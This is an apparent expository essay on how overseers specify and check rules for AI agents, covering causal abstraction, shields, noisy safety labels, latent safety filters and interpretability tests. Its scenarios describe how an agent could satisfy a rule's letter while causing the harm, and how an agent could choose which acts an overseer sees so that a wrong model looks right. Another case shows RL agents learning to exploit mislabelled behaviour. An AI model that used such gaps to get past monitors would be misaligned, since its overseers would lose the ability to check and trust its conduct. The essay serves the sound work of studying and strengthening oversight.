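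Philosophers have long discussed a similar circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents James Woodward's reply, which sets four conditions on an intervention on X meant to test whether X causes Y. The intervention must be the only thing that determines X, affect Y only through X, share no cause with Y that bypasses X, and leave Y's other causes unchanged. These conditions are causal, but none of them is about whether X causes Y. For example, a doctor can learn that handing out pills makes patients feel better through expectation alone, and can design a trial that accounts for it, without knowing whether the drug works.

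Woodward's reply shows that an experimenter can avoid the circle if they already know a good deal about the other ways the act can affect the outcome, but that is a lot to expect of an overseer. In the two-heater room, the overseer would have to know that each heater warms its own half directly rather than through the average, and anyone who knew that would already see the problem with "room temperature".

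Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024) raise a related doubt in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, where they imagine a box with several knobs and displays. Someone who can see the wiring may be able to tell which knob acts on which display, but anyone else can only watch which displays change, and so faces the same circularity. They ask why the link between a knob and a display should be easier to discover than the links among the displays, since finding either means opening the box. A quantity such as gross national product has no wiring to inspect, and it is unclear which policies would count as directly changing it and nothing else.

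### Four reasonable requirements that can't all hold

Perhaps a better interpretation exists that keeps everything we want. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald state what that would be:

- **D1.** If an act's results are exactly what the model predicts for some intervention, the act counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An act doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **D3.** Whether an act counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the modeller's list.
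- **D4.** An act that creates dependences the model's arrows rule out doesn't count as any intervention.

They prove that, for every act that changes the probabilities, any interpretation meeting all four is the circular one. To see why, suppose Omar's act counts as "set B to 5", even though A came out differently from Sofia's prediction.

1. By D4, the results respect the arrows in Sofia's model. Some intervention then predicts exactly those results, because an intervention may replace as many of the model's equations as necessary. Here it is "set A to 1 and B to 5".
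2. Put that intervention on the list. By D1, Omar's act counts as it.
3. By D3, lengthening the list changes nothing else, so the act still counts as "set B to 5".
4. By D2, the two interventions must have the same predicted results. But one predicts that A varies around 0, and the other that A is always 1.

So the act can't have counted as "set B to 5". The same argument applies to any act whose results differ from the prediction, so only acts whose results match the prediction can count.

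The proof relies on letting modellers add any intervention to the list, however elaborate, so that they can always find one that fits. They can avoid the proof's conclusion by restricting this freedom or by accepting that one act can count as several interventions.

### Ways out and what each gives up

Dropping D4 alone achieves little, because the circle remains for any model with an arrow between every pair of variables. The paper's example of dropping only D3 is a technical construction that its authors don't expect to be useful. That leaves D1 and D2 as candidates to drop.

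One interpretation gives up D1 by allowing only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes completely. Variables that the act leaves alone must still vary with their causes or, if they have none, keep their old probabilities. Under this interpretation, even someone who has never heard of LDL and HDL can refute the total-cholesterol model by experiment. However, an act that matches the model's prediction for a partial influence no longer counts as that intervention. An act that fully sets one variable and partly shifts another can also refute an otherwise good model, because only the first change counts as an intervention.

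The two-heater room shows a weakness in this interpretation. When the agent sets L to 45 and R to 5, M is always 25 and P is always 45. Because neither varies, P no longer tracks M, so the act counts as "set M to 25 and P to 45" and does not contradict the overseer's equation P = M. If the agent instead varied the average from day to day while keeping the left half 10 degrees warmer than the right, P would be M + 5 every day. P would still track M, so the act would count as an intervention on M alone, and the equation would fail.

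A stricter interpretation drops D2. An act counts as "set B to 5", whatever else it changes, if it brings B to 5 in a way that differs from how B normally depends on its causes, and the results are consistent with the arrows. Omar's act then counts as "set B to 5", as "set A to 1" and as both together, and Sofia's model fails. The two-heater act likewise counts as "set M to 25", so P = M fails immediately.

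Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald prove that if a model can reproduce every act's results by changing one variable at a time, it is always valid under this interpretation. Acts that change several variables at once can refute a model that should be kept. For example, in a room where a fan makes P = M correct, an agent might set the average to 25 and also hang a heat lamp over one chair. The hot chair then counts against the model, even though the model was right about the heaters.

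Such acts can also make a wrong model look right. In one of the paper's examples, a fair coin toss Z₁ influences Z₂, which is 1 with probability 0.6 if Z₁ is 1 and 0.4 if Z₁ is 0. Every available act changes both variables. One of them forces Z₂ to 1 and makes Z₁ equal 1 in 60% of cases, as would happen if Z₂ caused Z₁. With four acts tuned like this, the model with the arrow reversed passes every test and the original model fails. Such tuning would rarely occur naturally, but an agent that picks which acts the overseer sees could produce it.

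A model with coarse concepts is sometimes valid when a more detailed one is not. In another example, X₃ is the sum of X₁, X₂ and some noise, and the acts can set X₁, X₂ or both. Setting both also counts as setting X₁ alone, under which X₂ should keep varying. It doesn't, so the detailed model is refuted. A model that contains only the sum of X₁ and X₂ is valid.

Even when an abstraction is exact, a real act can count as an intervention for which the model predicts the wrong result. For example, a number from 1 to 4 can be recoded as two binary digits, with a high-level model that treats the digits as independent coin tosses. The two levels agree exactly on every act that sets the number. But setting the number to 1 makes both digits 0, so it counts as "set the second digit to 0", and for that intervention the model predicts that the first digit is 0 only half the time, when it is actually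 always 0. An overseer could avoid the error by always reading the act as setting both digits, as the recipe based on τ does, but then the model's claims about setting one digit would describe something nobody can do.

Counting every act that brings B to 5 also clashes with how people talk. The philosopher David Lewis observed that a party might have been lively if Otto had come, but dreary if both Otto and Anna had. The second case doesn't refute the first claim, because adding both guests is not the simplest way to add Otto. A third interpretation therefore counts only the simplest acts that carry out an intervention. For example, if people in a study of smoking also take up hard exercise to protect their hearts, their results don't isolate the effect of smoking.

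This gives up both D1 and D2, and it needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the model, because otherwise the reasoning becomes circular again. The verdict can depend on which measure is used. In the paper's illustration, a person walks to one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, two positions pay +1 and one pays −1. On the right, one pays +1 and two pay −1. The model predicts that going left pays +1 two-thirds of the time.

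- If the simplest act is the least specific one, going left means picking a left position at random, and the model is right.
- If the simplest act is the one with the fewest steps, going left means walking to the nearest left position. That one always pays −1, and the model is wrong.

Counting only simple acts as the modelled intervention suits a scientist, who can ask the subjects of a study not to do anything elaborate. It suits an overseer less well, because an agent may find an elaborate way to lower the average temperature. Under this interpretation, that agent has not carried out the modelled intervention, so the model makes no prediction about its act, even though this is where the overseer most needs one.

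Janzing and Garrido Mejia reverse the order of definition, starting with a list of elementary actions and defining causal direction from it. X causes Y, relative to the list, if some actions change X but preserve how Y depends on X, and the rest change how Y depends on X but leave X unchanged. They illustrate this dependence on the list with an urn of red and blue balls. A player may swap a red ball for a blue one, or the reverse, and may add or remove a red one. A swap changes the number of each colour by the same amount, but it counts as an intervention on the number of blue balls because the other actions affect only red. If the player could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the same swap would count as an intervention on the number of red balls.

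They admit that this dependence on the other actions may be worrisome. It means that when the agent gets a new tool, an overseer may need to reclassify acts already on the list.

### Fixing the classification before the outcome

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald write about testing scientific models. The application to rules that follows goes beyond their paper.

Suppose the overseer tells the agent to set room temperature to 25 and not to interfere with the hottest spot in any other way. The overseer's equation P = M fits every record from the years of central heating. The agent brings the average to 25 on 100 days. On 60 of them it heats both halves equally, and on the other 40 it heats the left half to 45 and lets the right fall to 5. Each time the left half gets hot, the overseer decides that the act counts as "set the temperature and the hottest spot" instead of "set room temperature".

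The table compares this habit with classifying acts by the agent's commands to the heaters. Under the second policy, any command that brings the average to 25 counts as "set room temperature to 25".

| Days with a hot wall | Wrong predictions, classifying by command | Wrong predictions, classifying by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 40 | 40 of 100 | 0 of 60 |
| 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 0 |

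Classifying acts by outcome gives the rule a perfect record however often the wall gets hot, so the record is no evidence that "room temperature" is a good enough concept for the rule. The overseer may reprimand the agent 40 times and still give the next agent the same rule. The agent also can't tell whether an act complies without using a better model than the overseer's to predict the hottest spot.

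The overseer should therefore write down, before the agent acts, which commands count as which intervention. The criterion may mention M, because an act that leaves the average at 30 hasn't set it to 25. It may also list background conditions, such as a running fan or closed windows. It must not mention P, the outcome the model is supposed to predict. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly recommends that experiments on AI reasoning specify what a change to a task alters and what it preserves. For a rule, that advice needs the restriction on P. If the overseer lists "the hottest spot still equals the average" among the things an act must preserve, the criterion becomes circular again, because an act then counts as the intervention only if the model's prediction holds.

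Overseers can still learn from failures and revise the classification. After 40 hot walls, they can reasonably decide that only equal heating counts as setting room temperature. The revision should apply to later acts, and the 40 errors should stay on the record. Unequal heating then has no counterpart in the model, so the rules will no longer cover it unless the overseer sets a default for unclassified acts, such as forbidding them until someone has reviewed them.

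A fixed classification lets the overseer see failures only if somebody tries the acts that would expose them, and the classification may itself be poor. When predictions fail, the overseer still has to work out whether to change the concepts, the equations or the classification.

People who share a laboratory tradition often agree on which real act counts as which modelled intervention without discussing it. That agreement is harder to count on when the system under study is a language model. Making the model more honest might mean training it on human ratings or training it to follow a written set of principles, and Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald note that no shared intuition settles whether these are the same intervention. They describe another case in which a language model proposes experiments, a person carries them out, and the language model judges whether a causal model has failed.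 The person and the language model may apply different criteria for what counts as changing only B, and the difference will go unnoticed unless they have written the criterion down.

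## Reading the rule's terms from raw inputs

Even when the overseer fixes a criterion in advance, such as "the average is at 25", something has to check whether it is met. In the two-heater room, a thermometer does this. For an agent that acts on camera images, the labelling function may be a neural network that takes in an image and outputs "the light is red" or "the pan is too hot". The earlier guarantee about compliance assumed that the labelling function is right.

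### How a shield enforces a rule

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. They placed a program called a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield blocks any act that could lead to a violation of the rule and otherwise leaves the agent alone.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. An engineer builds the shield as follows:

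1. Choose a labelling function that turns the state of the tank into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the level is above 99".
2. Write the rule as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds terms for time, such as "always" and "next", to ordinary logic. One part of the tank's formula is "always (level < 100)".
3. Write a coarse model of the environment that lists how the labels may change after each act.
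4. Have a program treat the rule and the model as a game. The environment picks the next labels, the agent picks the next act, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program finds all the positions from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks every act that could leave this set.

The game for the tank has 602 positions. The finished shield opens the valve when the level falls below 4 litres and forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so an agent that opened the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100 before it was allowed to close the valve again.

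The shield provably prevents violations because every act it permits leads to a position where at least one permitted act remains, so the agent never runs out of permitted acts. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it must, since after any blocked act, some environment that fits the coarse model would have a chance of forcing a violation no matter what the agent did next.

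### Why the environment model has to be cautious

The proof assumes that the coarse model includes everything the real environment can do, though the model may also include more. If the engineer assumes that at most 1.5 litres can flow in per second, the shield lets the agent open the valve at 95 litres, because under that assumption the tank will hold no more than 99.5 after three seconds. But the real inflow can take it to 101. If the engineer instead assumes up to 4 litres per second, the shield forbids opening the valve above 87 litres. The tank then never overflows, but some of its capacity goes unused.

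In causal abstraction terms, the shield's model predicts a set of possible descriptions that must contain the translated outcome, whereas the overseer's equation P = M predicted a single description. A very imprecise model can therefore still support a guarantee, as long as it errs by including too many descriptions.

An optimistic model can also cause the shield to stop blocking acts altogether. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the agent automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes. From then on, the shield permits every act. The shield can detect such an event, though, so an overseer could have it trigger an alarm or a safe fallback.

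None of the experiments required reading labels from raw inputs. One agent played the submarine game Seaquest from images of the screen, under rules about when to surface, but its shield took the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator's internal state. The shielded agent never broke the rules. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. These results are good evidence that shields work when the labels are correct, but they don't show how well shields work when a network has to find the divers in the image.

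If a label comes from a number with a bounded error, the margin result applies. With a gauge that can be wrong by 2 litres, the shield should forbid opening the valve above a reading of 91 litres. "There is a diver on board" has no numerical scale on which to set a margin, so the overseer has to work with the probability that the label is wrong.

### What wrong labels do

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose labelling function gives only probabilities. Their tasks use a reward machine, which has a few internal states, changes state as labels become true, and gives reward along the way. It can express instructions about order, such as "find gold, then go to the depot". But one wrong label can make the estimated state of the machine differ from the real one for the rest of the task.

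One common remedy, thresholding, treats every proposition with a probability of at least one half as true and every other as false. Li and colleagues show how this can fail, using the example of a car that must not cross an intersection on red. The car has no view of the traffic light when it drives in reverse. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding treats "the car ran a red light" as false every time the car reverses through the intersection. An agent trained on these labels has an incentive to reverse through instead of waiting for green.

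Another remedy keeps a probability for each state of the machine and updates it at every step, as if each reading were independent of the others. In one example, a robot has to make sure that three kitchen chores, including the dishes, are done. Each has a one in three chance of being done already, but the robot can't check from outside the kitchen. With independent updates, it can become almost certain that the kitchen is clean just by waiting outside. After t steps, the updates put the probability that the dishes are done at 1 − (2/3)^t, which is 87% after 5 steps and 98% after 10, although the correct probability is still one third.

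These effects were first measured in a grid world where a robot digs for gold and earns a reward for delivering it to a depot. The robot had a labelling function with adjustable errors about which squares contain gold. With perfect labels, every method did nearly as well as possible. Thresholding tolerated small errors but failed whenever an error moved a square's estimated probability of gold across 50%. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot dug repeatedly in the same square and each dig raised its estimate of having found gold. A version that treated repeated digs in one square as a single piece of evidence was much more robust.

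They then turned the traffic light and the kitchen into tasks with image inputs. Thresholding failed completely on the traffic light task, and independent updating failed completely on the kitchen task. Their own method, which trains a network to estimate the state of the reward machine directly from everything the agent has observed so far, did about as well as an agent that received the true state. But this kind of supervised training requires somebody to know the true labels during training.

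Repeating a label adds little reliability when the errors share a cause. Suppose a detector misses a red light in 5% of images. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the light in ten images in a row about once in 10 trillion cases. If slush on the lens causes the misses, the detector fails on all ten images together, and the chance of missing the light in every image stays close to 5%.

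The errors are also correlated with the agent's behaviour. The reversing car and the digging robot both learned the behaviour that was mislabelled, because the errors made it look rewarding.

Later work uses the probabilities differently. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) penalises the agent whenever its labels lead a rule-tracking machine into a state from which the rule can no longer be satisfied. The paper reports near-minimal violations in a Minecraft-like grid world, a shooting game and the fine-tuning of a language model. However, a penalty discourages an act without preventing it, and the method assumes that the agent can detect dangerous things.

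Their design also draws a fresh label at each step from the probabilities for the current state, which brings back the assumption of independence. Whether that is safe depends on how the rule uses the label. If the rule forbids touching lava, an agent that stays near something resembling lava will eventually draw the label "lava" and receive a penalty, so the mistake makes it more careful. But one of their rules permits contact with lava once the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, so a single false "wood" label can help the agent get permission too early. An overseer should therefore demand much stronger evidence for labels that grant permission than for labels that withdraw it.

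### How many examples a safety label needs

When nobody can write down which states are unsafe, the agent may have to learn this from examples. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) let an agent explore, record which states turn out to be unsafe, and cover all of those with boxes. A box is a range of values for each variable, such as a rectangle on a map. Every state inside a box counts as unsafe, including any that are actually safe.

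They use a classic result from learning theory to bound how many examples this takes. Let u be the error rate the overseer will tolerate and δ the acceptable chance that the examples turn out to be unrepresentative. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of possible shapes is, and equals 4 for a single rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Then it is enough to have

n = max( (4/u) · log₂(2/δ), (8V/u) · log₂(13/u) )

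With δ at 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Shape of the unsafe region | Tolerated error | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| One rectangle | 5% | about 5,100 |
| One rectangle | 1% | about 33,000 |
| Ten rectangles | 5% | about 504,000 |

The last row uses their bound on V for a union of shapes. Ji and Filieri note that these figures are usually much larger than an application needs. They are useful because they show that the required number is finite and how it grows.

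The tolerated error here is the share of safe states that the learner labels unsafe. Such mistakes make the agent too cautious, but overseers usually worry more about unsafe states labelled safe. The method prevents that second error in states the agent has already visited, but it assumes that unvisited states are safe, which is the opposite of what a shield's model does. The agent therefore discovers a hazard only by running into it. The method raised the safety rate during exploration from 30% to 57% in one grid world and from 68% to 78% in a simulation of a Mars rover, but many runs still ended in an unsafe state.

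The formula also assumes that later states come from the same distribution as the examples. An agent that favours certain states can raise the error rate, up to the k-fold limit derived earlier.

### Heat in an ordinary camera image

No number of examples helps if the inputs don't contain the concept. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a robot arm that holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must not let the wax get hotter than 72 degrees. The robot uses a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short code and predicts how the code will change after an action. A safety filter estimates the danger from this code and should take over from the robot's normal controller to lift the pan before the wax gets too hot.

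The researchers trained one filter on ordinary colour images and another on both colour and thermal images. In 20 trials, the filter with thermal images always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it 85% of the time. Wax looks different when it melts, but a colour image doesn't show how hot the wax is.

They also propose a check that an overseer can run before deploying the robot. It estimates what fraction of the uncertainty about safety the input removes:

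(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe", X is the image, and H measures uncertainty. To estimate the fraction, they train a simple classifier to predict the label from the code, adjust its stated confidence on separate data, and measure how much uncertainty remains given its predictions. These are the results for the wax:

| Input | Uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
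|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 22% | 87% | 63% |
| Thermal | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Both | 85% | 98% | 99% |

Accuracy alone could mislead an overseer into accepting the colour camera. If 87% of the images show safe wax, a classifier that always answers "safe" is 87% accurate but removes no uncertainty about whether the wax is safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe cases and on unsafe cases, is 50%.

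A weak classifier can miss information that the code contains, so the check's estimate is a lower bound, and a low value suggests but does not prove that the information is missing. The researchers also had only 40 recordings of the wax task for this check, and they set aside a tenth of them for the final evaluation.

A labelling function can pass the check and still be inadequate for a rule about what an action would cause. In a second task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and must not spill any. Colour images remove 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice has already spilled, but they don't show whether the bottle is full. A shield has to predict a spill before it happens, so a label that becomes correct only once rice is on the plate is not enough. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for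 more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem:

- **Wax.** They trained the world model to reconstruct thermal images from colour images, and then deployed the robot with only the colour camera. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its input still removed only 15% of the uncertainty. The robot had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, without being able to tell when it was necessary. It intervened earlier than the robot with a thermal camera, and at much more variable temperatures.
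- **Rice.** They recorded the predicted spill probability for 50 pours that ended in a spill, and set the filter's threshold so that only about 12% of such pours would pass. Afterwards, with a full bottle, both the colour-only robot and the one with touch went ahead with 14% of the pours. With an empty bottle, which can't spill, the robot with touch poured 60% of the time and the colour-only robot 18%.

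The overseer can thus make the robot safe without the missing information, but the robot will then refuse some harmless acts. These refusals are a minor problem when lifting a pan early does no damage, but a serious one if refusing to act hurts people.

### Information that the encoder throws away

The code computed from an image can omit a concept that the image contains. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that no classifier can make up for this. If an act is safe in one state and dangerous in another with the same code, a filter that receives only the code and the act is wrong about one of them.

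If the two states produce identical images, the overseer needs to give the robot another sensor. If the images differ and only the codes are the same, the overseer can keep the same camera and recover the difference with a new encoder, the network that computes the code.

They tested this with a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. A block sits somewhere in the maze and shows up only in the camera image. They compared filters that use three kinds of code:

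- the planner's own code, learned without safety labels
- a code from the same kind of world model, with safety labels added to its training
- a code from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels

To test whether a code retains the block, they made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous acts, using a method similar to the one for the rice. They set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest danger score among 598 dangerous acts with known outcomes and refused every act that scored at least that high.

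| Measure | Planner's code | Code with safety labels added | Separate safety code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All dangerous acts accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous acts involving the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe acts refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |

All three filters meet the target of about 2%, so an overseer couldn't tell from that figure alone which is safer. The filter on the planner's code can't detect the block. It reaches 2% by catching nearly all collisions with walls, but it lets through 15% of the dangerous acts that involve the block. If an agent's route led past the block, the filter would let through closer to 15% of its dangerous acts. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes and leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to pushes that a planner chooses.

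They also measure how many safe acts a filter must refuse because of the code it uses. They sort similar codes and acts into cells and calculate the share of safe acts whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe acts to avoid accepting any recorded dangerous act. The share was about 96% for the planner's code and 45% for the separate safety code. Real filters can make distinctions within a cell, so they refuse less, but the code with the lowest share also gave the least restrictive filter.

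In full runs through the maze, the ball reached 39% of the goals it could have reached when the filter used the planner's code. When the filter used the separate safety code, the ball reached 72%, the same as with no filter, and collisions with the block fell from 11% of runs to 1%. These results come from a single simulated maze, but the pattern makes sense more generally, because training a network to predict its own next code does little to make it retain a small object that rarely affects the prediction.

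### Robots with rules in ordinary language

People would like to give robots rules in sentences, such as "don't overheat the pan" or "don't spill the rice", but someone still has to decide which readings count as overheating or spilling. Kim and colleagues counted more than five visible grains as a spill, so a robot that drops four grains obeys the rule. They counted the wax as overheated when its *average* brightness in the thermal image passed a limit corresponding to 72 degrees. As in the two-heater room, a pan can scorch on one side without counting as overheated if the other side stays cool, because the labelling function averages away the hot spot that the thermal camera records.

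An engineer could avoid writing such definitions by giving the sentence and the camera image to a general AI model and asking whether the scene breaks the rule. The model then serves as the labelling function, and the rule is only as reliable as the model's perception.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols.

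The gap between average and consistent accuracy matters because a "never" rule requires every reading to be right. Suppose two robots each read a label correctly 97% of the time. One makes its mistakes at random, so it has only a 5% chance of getting 100 readings in a row right. Reading each scene three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate to about 0.3%. The other robot always misreads the same 3% of scenes, so repeated readings don't help.

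The best models in the exam got some questions right in every family, so they are not purely of the second kind, and repeating a question may help somewhat. But the exam's percentages don't carry over directly to a kitchen, because it asked single questions instead of testing robots at work, and its makers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. An overseer would have to measure both figures on the robot's own scenes.

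## Finding the overseer's concepts inside a neural network

An overseer could look for the rule's terms inside the agent instead of reading them from the world, as a shield or safety filter does. If the agent is a neural network, its activations are the low-level state, and the high-level model is an algorithm stated in the overseer's concepts, such as "estimate the temperature of the hottest spot, and turn the heaters down if it is above 30". The overseer wants to know whether the network carries out this algorithm and which activations hold the estimate.

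Neural networks suit this kind of test because researchers can overwrite any activation. But researchers still have to choose a translation map, and if they put no limits on the map, they can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm for its task.

### Why reading a concept out is not enough

Researchers often look for a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept. But the network may carry that information forward from its input without using it to produce its output.

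In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, which is the only condition a probe tests. The system must also use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

They also describe a hand-built network small enough to check the difference by hand. It takes two pairs of numbers, here all 0 or 1, and outputs yes if both pairs match (have equal numbers) or neither does. For (1, 0, 1, 1) the output is no, because only the second pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate concepts, B₁ ("the first pair matches") and B₂ ("the second pair matches"), and outputs yes if they have the same value.

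The network's first layer has four neurons:

- p₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and p₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- q₁ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and q₂ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let a = p₁ + p₂, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and let b = q₁ + q₂, which does the same for the second pair. The four neurons in the second layer hold max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output is

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

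and y = 0 means yes.

A probe can read B₁ perfectly from the second-layer neuron that holds a. Suppose a researcher changes this neuron from 1 to 0 while the network processes (1, 0, 1, 1), to make the network treat the first pair as matching. Changing B₁ in the algorithm would change the answer to yes. But the network still answers no, because |a − b| comes from two other neurons, which keep their old values. The output is 1 − 0.99 × 0 = 1. So although B₁ can be read from this neuron, changing the neuron doesn't change whether the rest of the network treats the first pair as matching.

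### Swapping part of one run into another

An interchange intervention tests the causal role of activations by copying them from one run of the network into another. To test whether p₁ and p₂ together hold B₁, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 0, 1, 1). Here p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, and the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 1, 0, 1), whose first pair matches. Here p₁ and p₂ are both 0.
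3. Run the base input again, but overwrite p₁ and p₂ with their values from the source run. Now a = 0 and b = 0, so y = 0 and the answer is yes.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. B₁ takes its value from the source input ("matches"), and B₂ keeps its value from the base input ("matches"), so the answer is yes.

The answers agree. The researcher never needed to know which numbers stand for "matches", because the source run supplied them.

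Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap equals the algorithm's answer after the matching change. These are the scores for the hand-built network when all inputs are equally likely, with an extra neuron added that records a but connects to nothing:

| Activations copied | Accuracy of a probe for B₁ | Interchange intervention accuracy |
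|---|---|---|
| p₁ and p₂ | 100% | 100% |
| The second-layer neuron that holds a | 100% | 62.5% |
| The unconnected neuron | 100% | 50% |

The unconnected neuron scores 50% because half of all source inputs have the same value of B₁ as the base input. In those cases the algorithm's answer doesn't change, so a swap that has no effect counts as correct. An overseer therefore needs to know what an irrelevant neuron would score before interpreting a score of 60%.

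### Concepts spread across several neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each concept in its own neurons. Suppose that u is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, that v does the same for the second pair, and that a network stores n₁ = u + v and n₂ = u − v. If both pairs match in the base input and neither matches in the source input, then (n₁, n₂) is (2, 0) for the base and (−2, 0) for the source. Copying n₁ from the source into the base therefore changes both concepts. To change only the first, a researcher must recover u and v from the neurons, replace u with its source value, and convert back, which gives (0, −2).

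This re-coding is an alignment map, an invertible function from activations to new coordinates. Distributed alignment search finds one by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many of the new coordinates will hold each concept.
2. Start with an arbitrary alignment map from a chosen family, such as rotations.
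3. Take a base input and a source input, run the network on both, and re-code the activations at the chosen layer.
4. Replace the concept's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, convert back to activations, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the map to make the algorithm's answer more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.
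6. After many repetitions, measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

The training signal comes only from the final answers. The procedure never directly checks whether the chosen coordinates represent the concept. Researchers treat a high score as sufficient evidence that they do.

The method had an early success with a network trained to compare two pairs. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that researchers could not match the algorithm's concepts to sets of neurons, but could match them after rotating a layer's activations.

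Constructive abstraction doesn't allow concepts to share neurons. Ordinary interventions don't solve this, because overwriting a shared neuron also erases its contribution to other concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a more general framework built on interventionals, operations that take a variable's existing equation and return a new one. For example, "make the tens digit 8" turns 347 into 387 and 512 into 582, whereas setting the number to a constant would overwrite the other digits too.

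Without restrictions, an interventional could turn a model into any other model with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore focus on sets of interventionals that combine as ordinary interventions do. Operations on different targets must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same target must override the first. Setting digits meets both requirements, but flipping a bit fails the second because flipping it twice restores the original value. They prove that a set built from simple operations that meet these requirements behaves exactly like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables, as if each digit were a variable of its own.

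To find a concept in a network, a researcher first uses an invertible re-coding to describe the network in new variables, then uses a constructive abstraction to group those variables into concepts. Geiger and colleagues prove that the re-coding by itself is always an exact transformation. They use this framework to describe many methods that researchers had developed separately, including swapping activations, deleting concepts and steering a model by adding to its activations. But the framework doesn't specify which re-codings a researcher may use.

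### A re-coding that does the network's work

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of why that choice matters. Their circuit for comparing two pairs has two intermediate values. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ records the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on anything.

Now suppose we re-code (D₁, D₂) as (D₁, E), where E is 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, and E equals B₂. In a base input where only the second pair matches, D₁ = 0, D₂ = 0 and E = 1. If we copy D₁ = 1 from a source input and keep E = 1, D₂ must equal D₁, so D₂ becomes 1 and the circuit answers yes, which matches the algorithm's output. The circuit and the algorithm agree in this way for every pair of inputs, so the score is 100%.

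Copying D₁ would have scored 50%. The re-coding raised the score by comparing the pairs itself and writing the result into D₂. No rotation could do this, because if D₂ starts at "yes", the algorithm requires it to become "no" whether D₁ changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and a rotation would push D₂ in opposite directions for these two changes.

### Why unrestricted maps fit everything

Sutter and colleagues prove that this can happen in almost any network. If an algorithm and a network solve the same task, and the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer, then some map makes every interchange intervention agree with the algorithm. The theorem has five assumptions:

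- **The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.** This is true of texts and digital images.
- **Every layer preserves the input.** Different inputs always produce different activations.
- **Every layer can produce every output.** For each possible answer, some activations at that layer lead to it.
- **The network is large enough.** Its layers have room for the algorithm's concepts in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
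- **The network solves the task.**

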